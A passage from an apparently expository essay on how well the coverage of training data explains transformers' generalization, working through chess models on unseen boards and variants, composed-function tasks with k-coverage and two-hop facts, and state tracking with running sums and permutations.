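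Agreement with Stockfish fell much further on boards with extra pieces, from 56.3% on ordinary test positions to 30.5%, but part of this gap may come from the measurement. Even on ordinary positions, the version of Stockfish used for scoring agreed with the dataset's labels on only 63 of 100 boards, so a model that reproduced every label would score about 63%. Extra queens probably lower this agreement further, since several moves may then force checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues gave all such moves the same value and chose the label arbitrarily among ties, so a model trained on these labels could disagree with the engine and still play a winning move.

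The model's 30.5% is also less impressive than it looks because boards with extra pieces more often leave the player with very few legal moves. On 18% of these boards, the player had at most two legal moves, and on another 17% only three or four. Choosing legal moves at random would therefore match the engine on at least 13% of them, compared with roughly 6% of ordinary positions. Comparing the model with one trained on the unfiltered dataset would show how much of the fall comes from leaving these boards out, but the researchers don't report this comparison.

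By my rough estimate, the crowded boards have about 65 legal moves each. A random legal move would then match the engine's first choice 1.5% of the time and one of its top ten 15% of the time, close to the model's 2.0% and 13.8%. The model could still win, because White has so many extra pieces that a large share of the legal moves probably keep a winning position.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, argue that legality is better evidence of generalization than move quality because the rules are the same in every position, whereas good moves may be harder to find in unfamiliar ones. They gave general-purpose language models a text description of the board, but this was not enough to ensure legal play. At its lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose illegal moves in 0.2% of well-known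 opening positions and 51.6% of positions with randomly placed pieces.

But choosing a legal move can also be harder on random boards. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random boards and 0.4% of the openings. Positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. Among positions not in check, illegal moves were still more common on random boards than after random play, so check explains much, but not all, of the increase.

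### Full games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár also entered their model in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In the Horde variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The opponents in Horde were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports unusual rules.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
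| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Tournament score, with draws as half a win | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |

If errors were independent, a player with a legal-move rate of 95.96% who makes 40 moves per game would complete only 19% of games without an illegal move. At the Chess960 rate, the figure would be 77%.

The model's score dropped by 25 percentage points in Chess960, even though a strong engine played the first ten moves for both sides, so the model never had to play the opening. On Lichess, its ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same, at 1,550 and 1,571. The researchers think the ratings were close because human players also rely on familiar patterns, whereas Stockfish searches for a good move in any position. But they couldn't control who played the model. Its opponents were people in 14% of its standard games and 57%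 of its Chess960 games, and computer programs in the rest.

Horde is a different kind of test because it changes the goal. The best move on a given board may differ from the best move in standard chess, so the basic assumption of covariate shift fails for move quality. The model still won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, perhaps because capturing pieces is useful under both sets of rules.

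In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti tested language models on the same positions under standard rules and under atomic rules, in which a capture also destroys neighbouring pieces. On average, the models' moves reduced their winning chances by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard rules. Better coverage of board positions couldn't by itself remove this kind of error.

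### Applying the rules is not the same as tracking the board

The experiment with unseen boards tests whether a model can apply the rules to a new state, but not whether it could work out that state from an unusual history. This model receives nearly identical inputs for two games that reach the same board, with differences at most in details such as the move number. It would therefore pass most compression tests without having to learn that the histories are equivalent.

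Marosi and Antal (2026) test tracking more closely in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters on move lists from games in which nobody was ever in check. They then gave the models ordinary games up to the first check. The models put 45% to 52% of their probability on legal replies, compared with 85% to 91% for models trained on games with checks.

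Although the models gave about half their probability to illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, they could still track much of the board. When there were at least two legal replies, the legal reply they ranked highest was the move actually played in 65% to 68% of cases, close to the 68% to 71% for models that had seen checks. Choosing a legal reply at random would give 29%. Marosi and Antal also compared pairs of boards on which the same two moves swapped legality. The models ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% to 78% of pairs, which a model that ignored the board would never do.

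### Generalization, or good coverage of the parts?

The unseen-board results can be read as showing that the model generalizes where coverage theory gives no guarantee that it will. Because of non-identifiability, another model could fit the training positions equally well but fail whenever a player had an extra queen. This model chose a legal move on 97.2% of boards with extra pieces, so on this reading something about the architecture or the training process must have favoured rules that also work on those boards.

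The other reading is that the extra queen was not new to the model, because a player's second queen moves exactly like the first. If the model represents each piece separately, coverage should be measured by individual pieces and moves. By that measure the training data covered the unseen boards well, since it has about 525 million positions, or an average of 267,000 for each of the 1,968 possible moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) lists internal features of this kind in a chess model, including one that detects an opponent's knight with perfect precision and recall. These features make the reading plausible, but they don't show that the model tested on unseen boards works the same way.

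Rules involve fewer parts than strategy, which gives some reason to expect them to generalize better. Whether a move is legal depends mainly on the piece, the squares it crosses and any threat to the king, while the best move may depend on the whole board. But nobody specified the parts before the experiment, so the explanation is partly fitted to the result. If strategy had generalized to all the test positions, as it did to the puzzles, we could have said that the training data covered the necessary tactical patterns.

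Even the simplest version of coverage theory, which counts how often each piece makes each move in the training data, does not easily explain the errors on the crowded boards. Knight and rook moves are common in ordinary games, and these boards have no pins or checks, yet 9.8% of the model's moves were illegal. The errors must depend on how the pieces are combined, which a count of separate moves leaves out.

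Marosi and Antal's experiment is a better test because it removes one part of the game from training. Counting the parts covered in training correctly predicts that a model will be less likely to make a legal move when a player is in check, but it is less clear what should count as a part. Marosi and Antal trained their smallest model on 3,072 example replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block by putting a piece in between. The probability of a legal reply to such checks rose from 57% to 90%. On boards where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%, but training on examples of blocking raised it to 89%. Testing the two kinds of reply separately showed that "responding to check" was too broad a category for this model.

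Researchers could run a similar experiment by removing every training position with a knight on certain squares, then testing the model on positions with a knight there. They could predict beforehand that the model would fail if it had learned each square separately and succeed if it had learned a general rule for knight moves.

### Unseen chess boards on the off-support test

The density ratio is infinite for every set of unseen boards, yet the model's moves are legal between 90.2% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the set, and agree with the engine between 2% and 67.7% of the time. The ratio therefore can't explain the model's success or the differences between sets. Coverage of individual pieces and moves could explain why most moves are legal, but it doesn't explain the errors on crowded boards. Othello-GPT had to work out unseen boards from a list of moves to succeed after C5 openings,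 which were missing from its training data. The chess result extends this finding to much stranger boards, but only for a model that doesn't have to work out where the pieces are.

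## Composed functions: coverage of parts and of combinations

In chess, it is hard to decide in advance what counts as a part of a position. Experiments with composed functions avoid this problem because the researchers choose the parts and control which combinations appear in training.

In the simplest version, the input is three symbols, a, b and c, and the answer is f2(f1(a, b), c). The training data contain only inputs and answers, not the intermediate value f1(a, b), which corresponds to the board in Othello. Different pairs (a, b) can produce the same intermediate value, just as different histories can lead to the same board. The answer depends only on that value and c.

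### Working out which pairs are interchangeable

Suppose the training data contain the answers in this table, where a dash marks a missing combination.

| Pair (a, b) | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | 4 | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| (5, 3) | 4 | 9 | – | 6 | – |
| (1, 6) | – | – | – | 6 | 3 |
| (8, 8) | 4 | 2 | – | – | – |

The pairs (2, 7) and (5, 3) give the same answer in both contexts they share, c = 1 and c = 2. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can fill in 6 for (2, 7) with c = 4 and 1 for (5, 3) with c = 3. The pair (8, 8) matches them at c = 1 but not at c = 2, so it must have a different intermediate value. The table doesn't determine its answer for c = 3.

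*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a measure called k-coverage. Two fragments count as equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same answer in all of them. An input is in the k-coverage if a chain of substitutions between equivalent fragments connects it to a training input. In the table, (2, 7) with c = 4 is in the 2-coverage because one substitution, supported by two contexts, leads to a training input. With c = 5, (2, 7) needs two substitutions, first to (5, 3) and then to (1, 6). The second has only one supporting context, so this input is in the 1-coverage but not the 2-coverage.

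An algorithm can compute k-coverage from the training inputs and answers alone, without access to f1 or f2.

### Why one piece of evidence was not enough

Chang and colleagues used 50 symbols and chose both functions' outputs at random, so the models could not exploit regularities such as f1(a, b) = f1(b, a). They set aside 30% of each function's inputs, which left about 61,000 possible triples, and trained GPT-2 models on samples of those triples. One test set contained new triples whose two steps had both occurred in training. The other contained triples with at least one step that had not occurred in training.

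With 5,000 training triples, every item in the first test set was in the 1-coverage. But GPT-2 needed about 20,000 triples to learn the task completely within 100 passes after fitting its training data. To find out which items the model learned slowly, Chang and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 triples for 50,000 passes and grouped the test items by the highest k at which each was covered. Items covered at higher k reached high accuracy much sooner, while those covered only at low k lagged behind even after very long training.

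Accidental agreement probably explains much of this delay. Any two answers match by chance about one time in 50. By a rough calculation for 10,000 training triples, a typical pair agrees with about 25 other pairs in the only context they share, but only about half of those have the same intermediate value. It also agrees with about eight pairs in two or more shared contexts, and almost all of those have the same intermediate value. Agreement in at least two contexts is therefore needed to show with near certainty that two pairs have the same intermediate value.

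On the second test set, accuracy stayed at chance (about 2%) throughout training. This is weak evidence about GPT-2 because the missing function values were random, so no learner could have worked them out.

GPT-2's activations grouped together pairs with the same intermediate value, and the groups were tighter for items with more evidence (higher k). Replacing these activations changed the answer, so the model used them.

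Chang and colleagues proved that with n symbols, a learner that requires k pieces of evidence needs roughly n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) training triples, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2. They measured exponents of 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 in GPT-2 models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as much data, and a larger model doesn't reduce this growth.

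Chang and colleagues also tried a task in which b affects the answer twice, once through f1 and once directly through f2. Two pairs with the same intermediate value are then interchangeable only if they also have the same b. They predicted that the model would form a separate representation of each intermediate value for each b. After 36,000 passes through 50,000 triples, GPT-2 reached 96% accuracy, and its activations were grouped by the intermediate value and b together, as predicted. A probe for the intermediate value alone might miss this representation, even in a model this accurate.

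### Facts that appear in only one role

A model's architecture can also affect which parts count as familiar. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that combine two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the birth year of Barack's wife. Their data used artificial symbols instead of names. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts, but built the two-step training questions from only some of them. The other facts, called isolated here, appeared only on their own.

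The model learned every isolated fact. After long training, it could also use an isolated fact as the first step of a new question, but its accuracy stayed near chance when the isolated fact was the second step.

Zhang and colleagues traced this failure to which layers look up the facts. In a two-step question, the lower layers find Michelle and the upper layers must then look up her birth year. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers do the whole lookup and the upper layers only convert the result into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look up the isolated facts. Training just the upper layers further on those facts greatly improved the results, which supports this explanation.

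They then trained a looped model, which passes its activations through the same four layers twice. With the original training data, it learned to answer all the kinds of two-step question. The ordinary transformer had never been trained on the part "this fact as a second step", but for the looped model that part was the same as the fact on its own.

Venuto and Venuto (2026, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*) solved the problem for an ordinary transformer by changing the data. They repeated each individual fact in a second format, with a placeholder that moved it to the position of the second step. Accuracy on two-step questions built entirely from isolated facts rose from near zero to perfect, although the training data still contained no two-step questions with those facts.

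This didn't work when only the isolated facts appeared in the new format. Both models had the same exposure to those facts in the second position, so counting facts by position can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the other facts link the new format to two-step questions because they appear in both. This resembles k-coverage, where the learner needs shared examples to treat two things as interchangeable.

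### New orders of familiar functions

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, varied the functions, whereas the experiments above kept the functions the same and varied the inputs. Each input listed a sequence of functions and the letters to apply them to. The researchers trained small transformers on some function sequences and tested them on others. Direct models learned to output only the final result, while step-by-step models also learned to output the result of each function.

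One dataset used six random tables, each of which replaced every letter with another. The other used operations on strings, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or finding the most frequent letter. For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the possible sequences to training and 20% to testing.

With the replacement tables, the direct models' accuracy on new sequences was 0% for every length from two to six functions, but it became nearly perfect when the researchers added a function that does nothing. The direct models also did well on many sequences of string operations. The step-by-step models were nearly perfect in all these cases.

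Pruthi and colleagues attribute the direct models' successes to composition equivalence, where different sequences produce the same output. For example, moving the do-nothing function changes how the sequence is written but not its output. A direct model can therefore answer correctly by recognising a complete function it has already learned, without combining the parts in a new way.

To test this, they grouped equivalent sequences of six string operations and varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training.

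| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Direct model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The trend is strong, but it depends on a loose definition of equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues linked two sequences if their outputs matched on just 1% of inputs, and chains of links formed larger groups. When they required matches on 95% of inputs, accuracy was 84% with no shared groups and rose only to 91% with full sharing. Partial overlap between functions evidently helps the models a great deal. The groups may also differ in other ways. For example, the sequences in one group they describe usually end with different operations from those in another, so keeping groups apart can change which functions appear in the last positions during training.

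Their second measure, module coverage, compares how often each function occurs in each position in training and in testing. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the test data, so it is a density-ratio measure applied to parts instead of whole inputs. A similar measure covers pairs of neighbouring functions.

Accuracy fell steadily as the position measure rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. This was partly because the more skewed training sets contained fewer different sequences. Controlling for this made the effect of position on the string operations smaller, but it was still significant. The step-by-step models also did worse on sequences with many more or fewer active functions than the training sequences had. Functions in these sequences often appeared in unfamiliar positions.

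Good module coverage does not guarantee success. In the random split, the training set contained 576 of the 720 possible orders of six replacement tables, so every function was common in every position. The direct models still got every new order wrong. Pruthi and colleagues report clear trends for each measure, but no formula that predicts accuracy from both.

Covering every pair of parts may be a useful compromise between covering each part once and covering every combination. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports that robots' success on new instructions levelled off after training on about 8 of 16 possible tasks in one experiment and 16 of 64 in another. It attributes much of this success to pairwise coverage but notes that longer tasks may require covering larger groups of parts.

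### What a guarantee requires

Under strong assumptions, a model that has learned the parts must get every new combination right. The easiest case is a sum, f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), where training includes every value of a with b = 0 and every value of b with a = 0. Any other answer is then

f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0).

Suppose f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). If f(3, 0) = 5, f(0, 4) = 8 and f(0, 0) = 2, then f(3, 4) must be 5 + 8 − 2 = 11. With 100 possible values for each input, training on the 199 combinations in which at least one input is 0 determines all 10,000 answers. The density ratio is still infinite for the other 9,801 combinations because they never appear in training.

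Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a much more general version. Each part of the input passes through its own function, and a final function combines the results. Their theorem has three main requirements:

- The model uses the correct combining function, which the researchers specify in advance.
- Every value of every part that occurs in testing also occurs in training, in enough different combinations to reveal what it contributes.
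- The model fits the training distribution perfectly.

The second requirement is stricter than seeing each part once. If the task is to draw two overlapping shapes, for example, the front shape must move enough during training for every pixel of the back one to be visible at some point. The theorem also has some technical conditions, such as that the functions be smooth.

Without the first requirement, the guarantee fails even for the simple sum. As in the feature-coverage example, a model could add a product term, a × b, and still make no errors in training.

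Wiedemer and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training two networks of similar size to draw pairs of shapes from descriptions. One drew each shape separately and combined the drawings, while the other had no such structure. Training included every version of each shape, but only a narrow set of combinations. The researchers measured R², which is 1 for perfect drawings and 0 for a model that always outputs the average image. On familiar kinds of combination, the structured network scored 0.957 and the unstructured one 0.948. Over all combinations, the structured network scored 0.951, but the unstructured one scored −0.500. The unstructured network scored 0.931 when it trained on random combinations, so it had enough capacity for the task.

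The structured network failed in exactly the positions of a shape that had been removed from the training data. Another version of the network succeeded despite violating the theorem's second requirement, so its conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) gives an extrapolation guarantee for models that fit an arbitrary function to each feature, or group of features, and add up the results. Each feature's distribution must stay roughly the same between training and testing, but the combinations of features may change much more. The features must also vary independently enough in training, because the data can't show which of two features matters if they always change together.

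*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a condition closer to the two-step task. In its example, three inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Training includes six of the eight combinations and omits (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). A network that fits the six examples is certain to get the other two right if it first combines a and b, then combines the result with c, and uses exactly two internal codes for the intermediate value. A network with four codes, one for each pair (a, b), could fit the same six examples and get the other two wrong.

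Li proves that this kind of match between network and task is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee, and he checked the proof by computer. However, the necessity proof assumes that a guarantee is possible only if every step needed in testing, or something equivalent, occurred in training.

These theorems assume much of what we want to explain about a transformer trained on move lists. Nobody specifies that the model must compute a board and then apply the rules to it, or that it must represent histories leading to the same board in the same way.

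### A better measure that needs more information

Coverage of parts and combinations predicts failures in composed functions better than density ratios over whole inputs do. It can distinguish inputs with the same ratio and explain some successes on inputs where the ratio is infinite. These results support the general idea that models fail where the training data provide too little evidence.

Unlike a density ratio, part coverage can rarely be calculated without knowing something about the model. The looped and ordinary transformers were trained on the same facts and questions, yet an isolated fact in the second step was covered for one and not for the other. The two networks that drew shapes were also trained on the same data. To predict such differences, we need to know which parts the model represents separately and how it combines them. Part coverage therefore still doesn't support the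 claim that the training distribution alone explains a model's failures.

k-coverage comes closest to avoiding this problem, since it depends only on the dataset. It worked well in a task that Chang and colleagues designed to leave substitution as the main way to generalize. They note that a model might also exploit properties of a function, such as symmetry, or reuse one operation at several steps.

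Othello-GPT probably does something of this kind. To show that two move sequences are interchangeable, the training data would need two games that differ only in those sequences and reach the same board. Such pairs are rare in random games after the opening, so k-coverage of complete histories would wrongly predict failure through most of the game.

Nobody appears to have measured part coverage for a model that tracks a board and compared it with the model's errors. Pleiss and colleagues measured how often complete chess positions appear in databases. Coverage was high in the opening, lowest around move 30 and higher again from about move 49, when some games had few enough pieces to appear in endgame databases. Their measurements don't show how familiar the parts of an unseen position are. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* tests unseen boards but doesn't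 measure part coverage, and its model receives the board as input instead of tracking it.

Researchers could start with Othello by counting how often each of the 960 lines of discs flips in training, and how often each pair of lines flips in the same move. If Othello-GPT's errors were concentrated on moves that flip two lines that are each common in training but rarely flip together, coverage of combinations would explain the errors better than coverage of single lines.

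### Composed functions on the location and off-support tests

The location test gives a clearer result here than for the games or taxi routes. GPT-2 was slowest to learn the items with the least supporting evidence, and difficulty probably doesn't explain this because both functions were random. Late Othello boards, by contrast, are both rarer and harder. Density ratios would not have identified the slow items, because Chang and colleagues sampled the training triples uniformly and the ratio was the same for every item in the first test set.

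On the off-support test, two-step questions with an isolated fact have an infinite density ratio whether that fact comes first or second. The ordinary transformer learned to answer these questions when the isolated fact came first, but not when it came second. It could learn the second kind after Venuto and Venuto changed how single facts appeared in training, and the looped model could learn it without any change to the data. The ratio was infinite in every case, so the difference must come from whether the model had learned to use the fact in that position.

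## Running sums and permutations: one rule or a separate rule for each length

The looped transformer could use an isolated fact in either step of a question because the same layers carried out both steps. Tracking a state takes many more steps. A network can learn one update rule and apply it after every input, or learn a separate solution for each length of history. Both approaches can fit the training data perfectly, but they need different amounts of data and fail on different inputs.

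Running sums modulo m are among the simplest tasks that show the difference. The model reads numbers from 0 to m − 1, and the state is the remainder when the sum so far is divided by m. With m = 5 and the input 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the states are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The fourth state is 1 because 2 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Adding the last input, 4, to that state gives 5, so the final state is 0. There are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 such numbers but only five states, so trillions of sequences lead to each state. The update rule is a table with 25 entries, one for each combination of a state and the next number.

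Order usually matters for moves in a game but not for numbers in a sum. It also matters when composing permutations. Each input rearranges five objects, and the state is their current arrangement, one of 120 possibilities. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order. Earlier work showed that a model able to track a chess board could also solve this task, so the task captures part of what makes chess hard.

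### How many examples each network needs

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, used more than 200,000 training runs to measure how much data different networks need for these tasks. They compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks, which carry all information forward in a fixed-size memory. The recurrent networks were an LSTM and a dense state-space model, which multiplies its memory by a matrix that depends only on the current input, so it applies the same rule wherever that input occurs.

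For each task, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly. Since only one run had to succeed, a typical run may need more data. Training and test sequences came from the same distribution, so the density ratios were all close to 1.

The training examples came in three formats. The first gave only the final answer, which is 0 in the example above. The second gave the whole input followed by the worked steps 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. The third gave the current state at each number as the network read it. The table shows the number of examples needed when sequence lengths varied evenly from 2 to 20.

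| | Transformer, m = 2 | LSTM, m = 2 | Transformer, m = 5 | LSTM, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | not learned | 64 | not learned | not learned |
| Worked steps after the input | 744 | 13,400 | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| State at each number | 2,000 | 2 | 2 million | 80 |

With m = 5 and the state at each number, the transformer needed 25,000 times as many examples as the LSTM, and the dense state-space model needed only 10. The gap between the transformer and the LSTM falls to about 21 times if each uses the format that suits it best. Worked steps help a transformer because each sum it writes becomes part of its input, so the next step is a single addition. They make the task harder for an LSTM, which has to store the whole input before it starts the steps.

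The transformer needed far more examples when sequence lengths were mixed. With m = 5 and the state at each number, it needed 9,200 examples when every sequence had 20 numbers and 2 million when the lengths varied. This is surprising because a 20-number example in this format already includes the answer for every shorter beginning. Only one in 19 of the mixed sequences reaches the twentieth number, so a transformer that learned that position separately might need 19 times as many examples, or about 175,000, but it actually needed about 11 times that number.

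The LSTM's requirement rose only from 39 to 80 sequences. The mixed sequences are about half as long on average, so the number of labelled states was similar, at 780 and 880.

### The sharing factor

Ebrahimi and colleagues measure this difference with a sharing factor. Let N(n) be the fewest examples a network needs to learn sequences of length n alone, and let N(joint) be the fewest it needs to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. Then

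sharing factor = [N(2) + N(3) + … + N(L)] / N(joint).

Suppose nine lengths take 100 examples each when learned separately, but 300 mixed examples are enough for all nine. The factor is then 3, because examples of one length also helped with the others. A factor near 1 means that learning the lengths together saved almost no data. A factor below 1 means that training a separate network for each length would take less data.

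For sums modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the transformer's factor was about 1 or lower in every format. It was lowest, at 0.28, when worked steps followed the input, although the transformer also needed the fewest examples in that format. There, it learned length 5 from 33 examples and length 10 from 30, but needed 1,100 for all nine lengths together. Both recurrent networks had factors of about 1 in that format and well above 1 in the other two. In those two, Mamba shared slightly more across lengths than the transformer, but far less than the recurrent networks. Ebrahimi and colleagues found similar patterns for permutations of five objects, and for transformers modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia.

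The sharing factor was closely linked to success on longer sequences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer never scored above 4 on sequences twice as long as the longest in training. When the state appeared at each number, the dense state-space model was almost always perfect, and so was the LSTM except in some tasks with large moduli. Both recurrent networks usually failed when they had to write the steps after the input, so a recurrent design doesn't guarantee that a network learns a reusable rule.

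*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to networks with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested on up to 64,000. On tasks like running sums, a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate at every length, while transformers failed beyond the training lengths. When the updates included swapping the values of two variables, the transformers didn't fully learn the task even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet learned it at those lengths, but one version became less accurate immediately beyond them and another at about ten times the training length. Much larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, also fell to chance accuracy on both kinds of task at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

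### More evidence for each decision

A network that applies one rule at every position gets more examples of that rule from the same data than a network that learns a separate rule for each position. The LSTM learned sums modulo 5 from 80 sequences, which contain about 880 updates, or roughly 35 for each of the 25 entries in the update table. Only about four of these sequences reach the twentieth number, so a network with a separate rule for that position would have about four examples to learn it from.

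The density ratio is 1 in both cases, so it can't explain this difference. The sample-size bound can explain it, because separate rules leave more candidate models to eliminate. To use that bound, we would need to know which set of rules training selects the network's rule from.

### Reaching the answer without going through the states

A transformer's design makes it hard to go through the states one at a time. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that each new state depends on the previous one, so a transformer has to compute it in a later layer and eventually runs out of layers. A model that writes out the steps avoids this problem because it can read its earlier answers.

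*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies solutions that need far fewer layers than steps, called shortcuts. These work because a network can often combine updates without knowing the state. For example, adding 3 and then 4 modulo 5 is the same as adding 2, whatever the sum was before. A network can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 updates.

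Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can represent a shortcut of this kind for any system with a finite number of states. A fixed number of layers is enough for running sums of any length, but not for permutations of five objects, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. They also trained transformers on 19 systems with sequences of 100 inputs, and the best of 20 runs on each system was more than 99% accurate.

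These shortcuts were fragile. To find a running sum modulo 2, for example, a transformer can count all the 1s at once and then check whether the count is odd. In training, half the inputs were 1s. When Liu and colleagues changed this share, the transformer's accuracy fell, and it did badly on sequences with unusual counts. An LSTM remained perfectly accurate. The pattern of errors is consistent with counting, but the researchers didn't examine the transformer's activations to confirm it.

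Density ratios help to explain the failure if we calculate them for the right quantity. Suppose 1s make up half of the inputs in training and 80% in testing. A sequence of 100 inputs with eighty 1s then has a density ratio of 1.6⁸⁰ × 0.4²⁰, or about 230 million. The ratio for a count of eighty 1s is the same, because every order of the same inputs is equally likely. But the ratio for a pair of current state and next input is at most about 1.6.

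An LSTM that updates the state one input at a time needs good coverage only of these pairs, whereas a transformer that counts needs good coverage of the counts. A million training sequences would almost certainly include none with 80 or more 1s. The same data can therefore cover the pairs well and the counts very poorly. Liu and colleagues say that a transformer can introduce intermediate quantities that are not part of the state, and then depend on how well the training data cover them.

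The transformer's accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position codes during training exposed the model to all the codes used in testing, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Unfamiliar position codes are therefore only part of the cause, as with the chess models that failed beyond move 150.

### Tracking only part of the state

A transformer may also learn a shortcut that tracks only part of the state. Every rearrangement of objects is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. A network can find whether the current arrangement is even or odd by counting the odd inputs, without using their order.

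*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports this behaviour in a transformer trained on permutations of four objects. After 5 million training updates, the model could reliably track the exact arrangement for only the first nine inputs. Between the 17th and 100th inputs, it correctly identified whether the arrangement was even or odd 99.67% of the time. When it got this right, it chose the correct arrangement 8.28% of the time, close to the one-in-12 chance of guessing among all the even or all the odd arrangements.

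This failure occurred on the training distribution, so a density ratio can't explain it. More layers might help. Zhang and Li's main transformers had three or four layers. On a similar task, Liu and colleagues' best four-layer model was 27.1% accurate, and their best 16-layer model was 99.9% accurate. Zhang and Li also trained recurrent networks with as many parameters as their transformers. Some of these recurrent networks went through stages of tracking only groups of arrangements before they learned to track the exact arrangement.

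### Removing the worked steps

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) taught transformers to write out every state of a running sum, then gradually removed the written states from the training examples until only the final answer was left. These models learned to give the answer directly, but models trained on final answers from the beginning didn't learn the task.

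Many of the models that went through this process were still accurate on ordinary inputs. Some of these had only one layer, so they can't have been computing one state per layer. But the models were much less likely to be accurate when the test inputs contained more large numbers. Models that still wrote out the steps did almost as well on these inputs as on ordinary ones.

All the test sequences were possible in training. With m = 5, the numbers 3 and 4 each made up about 41% of the test inputs, compared with 20% in training. The density ratio between test and training is therefore at most about 2 for a pair of state and next number, but it can reach 60 million for a sequence of 25 numbers. A model that works one step at a time relies on pairs that were common in training, while a model that gives the answer directly may depend on totals that were much rarer. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest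 a similar cause, which is that part of the network has to learn to compute the remainder of a sum of many numbers from evenly distributed inputs.

The models' success also depended on the modulus in a way that density ratios wouldn't predict. Direct answers were harder to learn for m = 11 and m = 13 than for 14, 15 or 16. A network can find a sum modulo 14 by tracking it modulo 2 and modulo 7, which are smaller problems, but a prime modulus can't be split this way. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that splitting the modulus allows a smaller network to represent the sum, and they conjecture that it also makes the task easier to learn.

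### When varied data select the general procedure

The training data can also determine which procedure a network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple copying task. Each sequence contains a trigger token followed by an answer token. When the trigger appears again, the model has to repeat the answer.

In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If both gaps contain three fillers, the answer is the fifth token and the second trigger is the ninth. A model can therefore use a positional shortcut, which copies the middle token. It can also use a general procedure called an induction head, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. Both always give the right answer in training, but only the general procedure works when the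 two gaps have different lengths.

Let q(g) be the share of training sequences whose gaps have length g. Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the gaps with the max-sum ratio,

R = the largest value of q(g)/g, divided by the sum of q(g)/g over all gap lengths.

If every gap has length 3, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, R is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8), or about 0.27. Longer gaps lower R further, to about 0.20 for lengths from 10 to 15.

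The theorem gives two thresholds for R, both on the order of 1/K, where K is the number of different trigger tokens. When R is below the lower threshold, the trained model copies correctly whatever the two gap lengths are, up to the maximum sequence length. When R is above the higher threshold, the model fails on some sequences. Unlimited training data does not change this result.

This happens because training strengthens both procedures at once. Sequences with gaps of 3 strengthen a link from position 9 to position 5, and sequences with gaps of 4 strengthen a link from position 11 to position 6, but all of them strengthen the general procedure. More varied gaps therefore weaken each positional link relative to the general procedure. R measures this relative strength for the strongest positional link. With more trigger tokens, the general procedure has to learn a link for each token, so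 each link gets less training and the gaps must be more varied to compensate.

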